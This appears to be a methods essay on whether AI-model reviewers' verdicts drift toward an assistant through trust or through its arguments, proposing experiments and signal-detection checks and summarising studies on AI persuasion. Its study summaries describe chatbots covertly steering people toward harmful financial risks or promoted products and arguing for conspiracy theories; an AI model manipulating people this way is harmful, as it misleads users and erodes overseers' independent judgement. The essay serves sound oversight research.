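Subtracting the comparison group's shift removes changes common to both groups, but it removes too much if some of that group start using the assistant at home. If a quarter of them do so and shift as much as the exposed group, the comparison group's shift on the 80 items rises from 2 points to 6, and the extra shift falls from 15 points to about 11. The company should ask about outside use at the end.

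With too few reviewers or items, the result is imprecise and could be too high or too low. If the extra shift varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of 15 × √(2/30), or about 3.9 points. The 95% interval around the company's 15 points would run from about 7 to 23.

That calculation ignores differences between items, and adding reviewers won't average those out. Suppose only eight items have a wrong believed leaning, and one is worded so ambiguously that everyone in the exposed group changes their verdict on it. That item alone could move the group's result by 12.5 points, whether the group has 30 members or 300. Wu and colleagues' statistical models allowed for differences between claims as well as between participants, and the company's analysis should allow for differences between items too.

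Drop-out will usually exaggerate the shift, because people who dislike the assistant are more likely to leave. If six of the 30 exposed reviewers are sceptics who don't move at all and the other 24 move by 22.5 points, the group average is 18. If the sceptics leave, the average rises to 22.5. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues' experiment, 82% of participants returned after at least four weeks, and the researchers found no significant difference in drop-out between conditions. With 30 people per group, a test for that difference could easily fail to detect the loss of six sceptics. The company should also report the result with everyone who left counted as unmoved.

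Excluding careless reviewers can introduce the opposite error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and analysed 288, and most of the rest had failed an attention check. That was reasonable in a study without exposure. But trusting an AI may lead an overseer to stop reading the items carefully. If the company removes everyone who fails an attention check in the second round, it may remove the reviewers who drifted most.

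## Varying trust and reasons separately in an experiment

Careful records help separate the effect of trust from the effect of arguments only if the company can find items where one occurred without the other. In an experiment, the company can separate them itself by randomly choosing who gets grounds for trusting the assistant and who gets its arguments.

### Four groups of reviewers

Suppose the company recruits 240 reviewers who have never used the assistant and divides them at random into four groups of 60. They all judge 120 pieces of advice, spend a few weeks on other work and then judge the same pieces again.

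In every group, the reviewers' other work is on spreadsheets, but only two groups have the assistant's help with it. The assistant gets almost everything right, which reviewers can check, and it never talks to them about advice. This should raise their trust in it without giving them a reason to change any verdict.

The company also gives short notes to one group that used the assistant and one that didn't. The notes contain the assistant's arguments about advice on four of the eight topics but don't name the assistant. Only the 60 items on the other four topics count toward the result, because the company wants to know what makes a shift spread across topics.

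In the second round, every reviewer sees the assistant's verdict next to each item, so she can defer to it if she wants to.

| Signed shift toward the assistant's side | Without its arguments | With its arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust not raised | 2 points | 9 points |
| Trust raised | 10 points | 20 points |

The group that got neither shifted by 2 points, perhaps because of practice or trust that reviewers already had. Extra trust alone added 8 points, and arguments alone added 7. If the two effects added up, the group that got both would have shifted by 2 + 8 + 7 = 17 points. It shifted by 20, so there is an *interaction* of 3 points, an extra effect that appears only when reviewers have both. Perhaps when a trusted assistant's verdict fits an argument a reviewer has just read, she takes both more seriously.

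Because of the interaction, trust's share of the shift depends on what the company wants to know. The group with both shifted 18 points more than the group with neither. Extra trust alone would have moved verdicts by 8 of these points (44%). If reviewers kept the arguments but lost the extra trust, 11 points (61%) of the shift would disappear. Splitting the interaction evenly gives trust 9.5 points, but the even split is only a convention.

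An experiment of this size could show that trust matters, but it probably couldn't detect the interaction. If shifts vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval is about 5.7 to 13.3 points for the average effect of trust and −4.6 to 10.6 points for the interaction. Narrowing the interaction's interval to 3 points either way would take about 400 reviewers per group, and that estimate ignores differences between items.

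### Changing one thing at a time

Besides raising trust, working with the assistant could improve reviewers' mood, or make them doubt their own judgement after they see it do better than them on spreadsheets. The company could give the other two groups an assistant that is right only 70% of the time, so that everyone has similar contact with an assistant. But Jones and colleagues found that people rely heavily on AI from the start, so part of the resulting gap between groups might come from the less accurate assistant lowering trust.

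If the trust-only group's verdicts didn't shift, participants' trust in the AI on spreadsheets might not have carried over to questions about landlords. Trust ratings for each topic would show whether it had. If it hadn't, the result wouldn't rule out an effect of the trust people gain from eight weeks of friendly talk with the AI about medication.

Removing the assistant's name from the notes may not hide who wrote them. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance, though they were right less than 75% of the time. Regular users of an assistant might recognise its style more easily. Staff could rewrite the notes in their own words, and the company could ask reviewers afterwards who they think the author was. (A note from nobody in particular still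 comes from the company, and some reviewers may defer to their employer.)

An argument can also persuade people without giving them a real reason. In *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if given a real reason. When the request was for 20 copies, the empty reason no longer helped.

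Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their 30 participants used an app that recommended food, and those who got empty explanations reported about as much trust in it as those who got real ones. The experiment was very small and measured trust rather than verdicts, but its result fits with the hiring study in which people agreed with an AI more when they saw its reasoning, even though it lacked a key fact.

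A fifth group could therefore read notes that look like arguments but give no reasons, such as "this advice is acceptable because it meets the standard for acceptable advice". If that group shifted by 6 points, compared with 2 for no notes and 9 for real ones, the content of the arguments would account for only 3 of the 7 points that the real notes added.

### Telling reviewers what the assistant favours

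The four groups show how trust and arguments can affect newcomers. The company can more directly test reviewers who have already spent eight weeks with the assistant. It picks a class of items that nobody discussed with the assistant, such as advice on quarrels with neighbours. It tells a random half of the exposed reviewers that the assistant tends to favour this advice and the other half that the assistant tends to disfavour it, without giving anyone reasons. All of them then judge the same items, and the company repeats the procedure in the comparison group.

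Because a coin toss decided what each reviewer heard, a principle learned earlier or a generous mood should affect acceptance equally in both groups. A difference between the groups therefore shows the effect of which way reviewers believe the assistant leans. In the odds model, if reviewers' own probabilities are spread evenly as before, those who think the assistant favours the items accept a share r of them and the others accept 1 − r, so the gap is 2r − 1.

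| Share of items accepted | Told the assistant favours them | Told it disfavours them | Gap | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison group | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Exposed group | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.68 |

Here, exposure has widened the gap by 16 points, or 8 in each direction. That matches the whole shift on undiscussed topics in the company's original study, so trust would be enough to explain that shift. If the gap had been 20 points in both groups, exposure would not have made reviewers more deferential, and the company would have to look for another cause of the shift.

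The company tells reviewers which way the assistant leans, so it needn't worry that they are attributing their own views to the assistant. But some reviewers may not believe what they are told. If a quarter of the exposed reviewers ignored the information, the group's gap would shrink from 36 points to 27. Others may take the assistant's supposed disapproval as a hint to look harder, and find a real fault. Their verdict then rests on a reason they have weighed, although they might never have looked for it otherwise. Asking for a short written justification would help identify these cases, but reviewers can also invent reasons for a verdict they have already reached.

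The stated leaning can also change trust. In the closest existing experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some participants to see a chatbot as politically biased. The stronger version lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive the chatbot was by 0.31 standard deviations and their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. The company should therefore choose a leaning that seems unremarkable either way.

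### Moral advice from a good and a bad adviser

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, came close to running the four-group design. They gave people in the UK everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

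In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by a language model. Half believed this, and half thought the author was a philosopher with a PhD. Answers were about 13 points more altruistic after altruistic advice than after selfish advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. But participants rated the philosopher as only slightly more reliable than the model (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), so the experiment can't show what a large difference in trust would do. In a dissertation on more extreme dilemmas, Wolff also found that AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice.

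The second experiment created a large difference in how participants rated an AI's advice. Its 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then asked an "AdviceAI" their own questions. The AI gave useful replies to some participants and useless ones to the rest, such as advice that included daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the advice at 38.0 on average if it had been useful and −33.4 if it had been useless. They then saw the original dilemma again, along with a sensible paragraph of advice attributed to the same AI.

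| Average movement toward the advice | Altruistic advice | Selfish advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After useful replies | 6 points | 18 points |
| After useless replies | 11 points | 18 points |

A good record gave the AI no clear advantage. The 95% interval for its effect on the average movement runs from a decrease of about 8 points to an increase of about 2, so a large benefit from trust is unlikely here, though a small one is possible.

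In the third experiment, all 663 participants used the useful AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group saw good reasons for it. A second group saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, matched for length. A third group saw absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Without reasons, people moved 7 points toward the recommendation. The published averages imply that they moved about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With absurd reasons, they moved 7 points away from the recommendation.

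Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough. On their account, a person skims the advice for signs of nonsense and, if she finds none, shifts her judgment toward it because the AI recommended it. An independent study they cite also found that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation had no further effect.

If people defer to any advice that looks sensible, whatever the adviser's record, that is fairly good news for the company. Their verdicts would lean toward the AI from the start, but they should defer about as much before the eight weeks as after, so growing trust wouldn't explain a shift.

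However, another explanation also fits the results. Everybody who met the useless AdviceAI also saw good reasons for its recommendation, so nobody got a bare recommendation from it. If people would have ignored a bare recommendation from the useless AdviceAI, then either a good record or good reasons may be enough to persuade someone. Both experiments would then find no difference even though trust and reasons both matter.

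The dilemmas were also familiar. Most people already know that an extra $100 is useful, so the "good reasons" may have given them little new to consider. An unfamiliar argument might be much more persuasive than a bare recommendation. Since no group answered the dilemma twice without advice, we can't tell how much of the 7-point movement came from the recommendation. Rereading that the laptop would sell for $300 may have been enough to tempt some people.

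Participants saw advice on the same dilemma they were judging, in a single session, and the experiments didn't test whether their answers to other dilemmas changed too. This is the main limit on what the experiments can show about a broad shift.

### From one conspiracy theory to others

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, measured beliefs that the conversations had not covered. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes. Control participants talked to the same model about something neutral, such as their experiences with firefighters. In the first experiment, belief in the discussed theory fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

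Participants in that experiment also rated 15 widespread theories before and after. For the theories they had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. Regression to the mean may explain the fall in the control group. The conversation therefore lowered belief by about 6 points in theories it hadn't covered, over a third of its effect on the discussed theory. Two months later, the difference between the groups was still 5.3 points.

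These figures come from the original article and may change slightly. *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article in 2026. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their abstract still reports the effect on unrelated theories. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

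Costello and colleagues take the spread and persistence of the change as signs that participants thought the arguments through. A participant may well have learned to ask how so many people could keep a secret, and applied this to other theories. But trust could also have spread the change. Someone who has just watched an AI rebut her favourite theory can easily guess what it thinks of the moon landing, and may adopt that view. The control group shows that talking to the AI wasn't enough to produce the change, but a chat about firefighters gives people little reason to trust its judgement on conspiracies.

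The effect was larger among people who trusted generative AI more, which fits deference but would also occur if trusting people listened more carefully. A small piece of evidence suggests that the AI's reasons persuaded people. About 1.2% of participants, only about two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Their belief in it didn't fall significantly, even though the researchers had told the AI to argue against it.

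*Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, varied what the AI did in conversations with 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect when told to persuade without presenting counterevidence, so its willingness to take a side and people's existing trust in it weren't enough to reduce belief. But removing the facts may also have removed people's grounds for trusting the AI, since arguing without evidence doesn't inspire much confidence. The comparison therefore changed reasons and perhaps also trust, which the four-group design varies separately.

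Other experiments kept the facts the same but changed the supposed source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. People therefore don't need to think they are talking to an AI for their beliefs to change, but trust may still matter, because participants may have trusted the supposed expert just as much.

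Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that the label did matter for theories about COVID-19. Confidence in them fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The researchers gave the chatbot the same instructions in both conditions, so the supposed source seems to affect how far similar arguments move people, at least on some subjects.

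The follow-ups are fairly good evidence that facts were necessary to change belief in the theory under discussion. They are weaker evidence about why belief in the other theories changed. A better experiment would give some people the same facts without naming the AI as the source, then ask about theories that the facts don't mention. Those theories should include real conspiracies, as the original questionnaire did. A person who defers to an AI that she expects to reject every conspiracy would lower her belief in the real ones too, but someone who had learned to ask for good evidence should not.

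### Deceiving reviewers and telling them afterwards

Ballot and colleagues had to mislead participants into thinking the chatbot was human, and 87 people said they doubted it. The researchers excluded them, which probably left about 180 in the human-label group. They didn't screen the AI-label group this way, so the exclusion could make the groups less comparable. If the doubters changed by 7 points, like people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average change for everyone given the human label would be about 11 points rather than 13. The company should therefore keep reviewers who don't believe its story in the main analysis, and report separately how many there were.

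The company can avoid some deception. If the assistant's verdicts on quarrels with neighbours are mixed, the company can truthfully show half the reviewers an item the assistant accepted and the other half one it rejected. It can choose real spreadsheet tasks that the assistant does well or badly. The developer could also build two versions with different leanings and describe each accurately. These methods still give people a selective impression.

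If the company does need to deceive participants, it could partly follow the example of Landes and colleagues, who recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies that might deceive them. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and afterwards informed them about the limitations of such systems.

Telling people the truth afterwards, or *debriefing*, matters even more for overseers, because they will go on judging AI systems. A reviewer who still believes a false claim about the assistant's record or leaning could let it affect her later verdicts. The company should correct each claim specifically, check some weeks later that reviewers remember the correction, and keep verdicts from the experiment out of the training data. It may be able to run such an experiment only once with the same staff, because they will be suspicious the next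 time.

### Why a trust questionnaire can't replace the experiment

A much easier alternative to varying trust and reasons separately is to ask reviewers how much they trust the assistant before and after the eight weeks, then check whether the verdicts of those whose trust rose most also shifted most. The usual statistical method for this is *mediation analysis*. It estimates how much exposure raises trust (a), then how much further verdicts shift for each extra point of trust among people with the same exposure (b). The product a × b is meant to estimate the part of the shift that happens because exposure raised trust.

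This analysis can attribute an entire shift to trust when trust caused none of it. Suppose that half of the 30 exposed reviewers accept a good argument from the assistant. The argument alone shifts their verdicts by 16 points, and it also impresses them, so their trust rises by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Nothing changes for the other half or for the comparison group. The average shift in the exposed group is 8 points and the average rise in trust is 1 point, so a = 1. Each extra point of trust goes with 8 more points of shift, so b = 8. The analysis therefore attributes 1 × 8 = 8 points, the entire average shift, to trust.

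There is good evidence that trust ratings respond in this way. When Landes and colleagues randomly assigned people to advice, those who got altruistic advice rated the adviser's reliability at 73.0 out of 100, compared with 34.7 for selfish advice. Participants tended to favour the altruistic option anyway, so they probably rated the adviser higher for agreeing with them, although a selfish adviser may also seem less trustworthy for other reasons. Good reasons led to higher trust ratings than a bare recommendation did, although there was no clear difference in how far people's judgements moved. After the useless AdviceAI gave one sensible paragraph of moral advice, its average quality rating rose from −33.4 to 0.6.

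Ballot and colleagues used mediation analysis to explain why the human label worked better. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and the analysis attributed 3.9 points of the roughly 6-point difference to this. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have rated the other side as neutral because they now agreed with it. Ballot and colleagues raise the same problem about another of their ratings. *Just the facts* also reports that reasoning was the only persuasive strategy that significantly mediated the change in belief. Its experiment without counterevidence is more convincing than this mediation result because the researchers controlled whether the AI used facts.

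In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) explain that randomly assigning people to an exposure doesn't randomly assign the attitudes that follow from it, so anything that affects both trust and verdicts can distort b. They recommend experiments that change the supposed cause directly, but warn that a treatment meant to raise trust may also change something else.

Multiplying the average gain in trust by the average effect of trust on verdicts can give the wrong estimate when reviewers differ, even if both averages are correct. Suppose half of the reviewers gain 2 points of trust but never defer to anyone, while the other half gain none but would shift their verdicts by 10 points for each point of trust gained. Trust shifts no verdicts here, because the reviewers whose trust rose don't act on it. But the average gain is 1 point and the average effect is 5 points per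 point of trust, so multiplying them gives a 5-point shift.

The four-group experiment shares this last weakness. It measures how verdicts change when the company raises trust, but the eight weeks may have raised trust in different people. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that even an experiment that assigns both the exposure and the supposed cause generally can't measure how much of the effect ran through that cause if the two may interact. They propose designs that narrow the range of possible answers, including some that observe the same people under more than one condition.

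The company should still use its trust questionnaire, mainly to check whether the spreadsheet work raised trust and the unsigned notes left it unchanged. If the notes also raised trust, perhaps because reviewers recognised the assistant's style, the 9-point shift in the reasons-only group would not be the effect of reasons alone.

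## Checking overseers whose verdicts have already moved

The company planned the studies described so far in advance, but a developer may notice a shift only after it has happened. Suppose 200 reviewers have used the assistant every day for six months. They see the assistant's own verdict beside each piece of advice, and they now agree with that verdict 72% of the time, up from 60%. Nobody kept a comparison group, saved the conversations or asked the reviewers which side they thought the assistant favoured.

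The company can't reconstruct those six months, and some of the 12 points may come from something else, such as a new guideline. But it can still run four checks on what supports the verdicts today, which may differ from what first changed them. For example, a reviewer may have approved some advice because she trusted the assistant, then found a good reason for it a month later.

### Hiding the assistant's view

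For the first check, the company hides the assistant's name and verdict on a random half of the items, and staff rewrite the advice so that its style doesn't reveal who wrote it. New reviewers who have never used the assistant do the same task. If extra trust caused the shift, the experienced reviewers should agree with the assistant more than the newcomers do when its verdict is shown, but not when it is hidden. If the experienced reviewers have learned something about advice, they should differ from the newcomers in both cases.

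Unfortunately, people who have worked with an assistant for six months can often guess its verdict. Suppose that trust caused the whole shift, and that reviewers' own views are unrelated to the assistant's. Newcomers match the assistant on 60% of items when they see its verdict and on 50% when they don't, because they can't guess it. Experienced reviewers match it on 72% when they see its verdict. When they don't, they guess it correctly on 75% of items and defer to their guess as they would to a verdict they had seen. Under the simple odds model, they then match the assistant on 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 28% = 61% of items, compared with 50% for newcomers.

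The experienced reviewers are 12 points above the newcomers when the verdict is visible and 11 points above them when it is hidden. Trust explains all of the shift, but the company would conclude that it explains almost none.

People aren't always good at guessing, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some with help from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a random fifth of the books. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade said they had noticed any steering. Six months of daily use should teach reviewers more than one shopping session, but the company should measure what they know instead of assuming it.

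It could ask a separate group of experienced users to predict the assistant's verdicts, as in the planned study, and pick out the items where their predictions split evenly. If the experienced reviewers still agree with the assistant more than newcomers do on those items, trust is a poor explanation for the extra agreement.

Telling people more about the source is easier than hiding it, but the results are also hard to interpret. When Salvi and colleagues labelled the promoted books "Sponsored" and warned people about the chatbot, 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% wasn't statistically significant. In *Just the facts*, the chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well when the researchers announced beforehand that it would try to change people's minds, or presented the conversation as a debate. These results suggest that an AI can persuade people who don't think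 it is neutral. But participants in the conspiracy experiment could always see which side the AI was on, and they may have thought it well informed as well as partisan, so the framing left them a possible reason to defer to it.

### Lowering trust

The second check reduces reviewers' trust in the assistant to test whether their changed verdicts depend on it. The company gives 100 randomly chosen reviewers an accurate account of the assistant's errors in an unrelated area, such as reading bar charts. The other 100 read an equally long description of how the assistant handles charts, with no mention of errors. Both groups then judge advice again. The first group's verdicts should move back toward their old pattern if they depend on trust, and mostly stay the same if they depend on reasons.

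Suppose that agreement with the assistant falls from 72% to 65% among reviewers who read about the errors and to 71% among the others. The 6-point difference suggests that about half of the 12-point shift depends on trust. If the standard deviation of reviewers' changes is 15 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 points.

The true contribution of trust may be larger, because bad news about charts may barely affect trust in advice. At the carry-over rates in the experiment with one AI and three tasks, lowering reviewers' estimate of the assistant's accuracy on advice by 12 points would require lowering their estimate for charts by 28 to 40 points. So the company should ask reviewers afterwards how much they trust the assistant's advice. If that trust hasn't fallen, unchanged verdicts are not evidence about their cause. If it has fallen below its level of six months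 ago, the check will overstate the role of trust.

Reading about errors could also make reviewers stricter in general, so that they accept fewer items of every kind. Reviewers who have lost trust in the assistant should instead accept fewer of the items it favours but more of those it disfavours, because they give its objections less weight.

The errors must be in an unrelated area, because evidence against the assistant's arguments about advice would remove overseers' reasons for their verdicts as well as their trust in the assistant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 in the first experiment. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second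 conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, which suggests the damage can be undone. But we can't tell how much of the fall came from lost trust, because participants also learned that the claims they had relied on were false.

### Why trust-driven verdicts may stay

Overseers who reached a verdict because they trusted an AI may keep that verdict after they stop trusting it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of an AI's advice after learning that it was manipulating them. Their 488 American participants asked an AI for advice, and it secretly steered them toward something harmful, such as taking big risks with their savings. Of these participants, 238 saw manipulative messages pointed out on screen, with explanations of how they worked. This group's beliefs moved 3.3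 points out of 100 toward the AI's side, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

The researchers then told everyone that they had instructed the AI to manipulate people, and revealed its hidden aim. Both groups now thought less of the advice than before, but the group that had seen warnings still rated it lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, the warned group rated the advice's accuracy at 3.15 on average, compared with 3.93 in the unwarned group, and their intention to act on it at 2.81, compared with 3.63. Across five such ratings, the warned group was less favourable by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations.

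So people who found out late didn't end up with the same opinion as people who found out early. Perhaps people keep some of a good impression even after learning something that discredits it. However, the warned group had also read explanations of particular tactics during the conversation, so they knew more about what was wrong with the advice. The others had just rated the advice higher and may have wanted to seem consistent. Smith and colleagues didn't measure beliefs again after the debriefing, so we don't know whether the 15-point shift would have lasted.

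The e-book experiment measured participants' choices before and after the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Roughly a third kept the book before the reveal, and that share fell by only about 5 percentage points afterward. Some people had presumably come to want the book because of what they had read about it, which would be a reason to keep it whatever they thought of the chatbot.

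*Belief perseverance* is psychologists' term for continuing to hold a belief after learning that its basis was false. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with an unfamiliar task, in which 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates took part. The researchers told participants that they had done well or badly, then explained that this feedback was random and fixed in advance. Participants' impressions of their own ability still leaned toward the false feedback. In the second experiment, so did the impressions of observers who had watched the task and overheard the explanation. Discussing perseverance with participants generally removed their false impressions of themselves.

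A verdict may outlast the trust that produced it because people build their own support for a belief while they hold it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, examined this with made-up case studies suggesting that risk-taking firefighters did either better or worse at their jobs. Some participants wrote down why this might be so before learning that the cases were fictitious. A reviewer who approves advice because the assistant approves it may likewise think up a justification afterwards. She would then keep her verdict when her trust falls, because she would still have the justification.

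Verdicts may also return at first and then drift toward the assistant again. In the *sleeper effect*, people discount a message because of something that discredits it, such as an unreliable source, but become more persuaded later. One explanation is that they remember the message longer than their reasons for doubting it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a review, found that the effect was stronger when people learned of the discrediting information after the message. The company's reviewers are in this position because they read about the errors after six months of conversations.

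Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, call the effect notoriously hard to obtain or repeat. It also needs a message that would persuade people if they didn't doubt it, so a reviewer who has only seen verdicts without arguments may have little to remember. But Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, propose a variant closer to the company's problem, in which people who pay more attention to a credible source than to its weak arguments can become more persuaded over time. The company should therefore repeat the check after a few weeks and compare the two groups each time.

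Verdicts that return to where they started are stronger evidence of trust than verdicts that stay are of reasons. Suppose verdicts would return 60% of the time if trust supported them and 10% of the time if reasons did. An investigator who starts at even odds should raise her probability that trust supported them to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, if they return, but lower it only to 0.4/1.3, or about 31%, if they stay.

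### Asking for a reason and testing it on new cases

Asking reviewers why they changed their verdicts may not reveal the real reason, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by thinking of plausible causes, not by observing what went on in their minds.

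People may not notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and came to hold the views they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new views. A reviewer may likewise insist that she would always have approved this advice, although the records show that she once rejected it.

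This evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Later critics argued that people have some access to the causes of their judgements. Reviewers' explanations may therefore have some value, but we would expect them to sound plausible whether or not they were true.

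Reviewers' ratings of how much an AI influenced them aren't much better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall. The 65 students who became more accurate and the 26 who became less accurate both rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The students had rated only how much the AI influenced them, not whether it helped, and their ratings of the amount were sensible. A reviewer may therefore know that the assistant changed her mind without knowing whether it did so for a good reason.

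The third check tests whether reviewers apply their own reasons to new cases. Each reviewer writes a sentence or two explaining a changed verdict. Someone who doesn't know what the assistant favours then writes new cases based on that reason and notes the verdict it implies for each. The company picks some cases where the assistant agrees with the implied verdict and some where it disagrees. A few weeks later, the reviewer judges these cases, mixed in with other items, with the assistant's verdict visible.

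Suppose a reviewer says good advice must tell people when to get help. In a new case, the assistant accepts advice on a faulty boiler that never mentions when to call an engineer. The reviewer should reject the advice if she holds the principle, but she will probably accept it if she defers to the assistant.

Only cases where reviewers' stated reasons oppose the assistant's verdict can show whether the reviewers are deferring to the assistant or understand more. Suppose reviewers follow their stated reasons in 85% of the cases where those reasons support the assistant's verdict. Either deference or understanding could produce that figure. If they also follow their reasons in 80% of the cases where the reasons oppose the assistant's verdict, the reasons are probably real. If they do so in only 30%, they mostly side with the assistant.

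The new cases should also cover topics that reviewers never discussed with the assistant, since people can learn the right answer on one topic without getting better at judging others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

This check can fail a reviewer who has real reasons. She may know of exceptions that her two sentences left out, or the person who wrote the cases may have misread her. The company should have a second person work out what her reason implies, and drop the cases where that person and the case writer disagree. A reviewer could also pass with a reason she invented when the company asked, because she may apply it faithfully once she has written it down. Or she may apply a reason consistently after accepting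 it from the assistant without weighing it.

Stated reasons are more useful when an experiment supports them. *Just the facts* asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and those who credited factual argument rather than rapport tended to show larger falls. Nisbett and Wilson warn about plausible answers like "the facts convinced me," but the conversations without facts had weak effects, which makes the participants' accounts easier to believe.

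### Planting flawed outputs

For the fourth check, the company mixes outputs with known flaws into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers now understand more, they should be better than before at telling sound outputs from flawed ones, but if they only trust the assistant more, they should accept more of both.

The company also needs figures from before the shift. Experts examine a sample of outputs from six months ago and establish which were sound. They then prepare a new sample, and newcomers judge both samples to confirm that the flaws in the new one are about as hard to spot as those in the old one. For example, the reviewers might have accepted 80% of sound outputs and 30% of flawed ones six months ago, and 90% and 47% now.

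*Signal-detection theory*, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates discrimination from the acceptance threshold. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of its quality, and that she accepts it if the impression is above her threshold. Impressions of flawed outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of sound outputs follow one with a higher average. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is her discrimination:

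discrimination = z(share of sound outputs accepted) − z(share of flawed outputs accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The z-values for 80% and 30% are 0.842 and −0.524, so discrimination was 1.366. For 90% and 47% they are 1.282 and −0.075, so discrimination is now 1.357.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
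| Flawed outputs accepted | 30% | 47% |
| Discrimination | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy if nine in ten outputs are sound | 79% | 86% |
| Accuracy if half are sound | 75% | 71.5% |

The reviewers are no better at spotting flaws and have only lowered their threshold for accepting outputs. If nine in ten outputs are sound, their accuracy still rises from 79% to about 86%, because they now accept 90% of sound outputs and reject 53% of flawed ones (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 53% = 86.3%). Someone who accepted everything unread would be right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewers now accept 90 more sound ones and 17 more flawed ones. That trade may be good for recipes but terrible for medication, where a flawed output can do more harm.

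If the reviewers had learned to judge better, they might now accept 85% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. Their accuracy would be 84.5%, lower than in the table, but their discrimination would have risen to 1.88.

A lower threshold doesn't prove that trust rose, because a good mood or familiarity with the assistant's style could also lower it. Verdicts on items that the assistant disfavours can again help distinguish these causes. A reviewer who has noticed that nine in ten outputs are sound has good reason to lower her threshold, but she is still relying on the assistant's record rather than on her understanding of the item in front of her.

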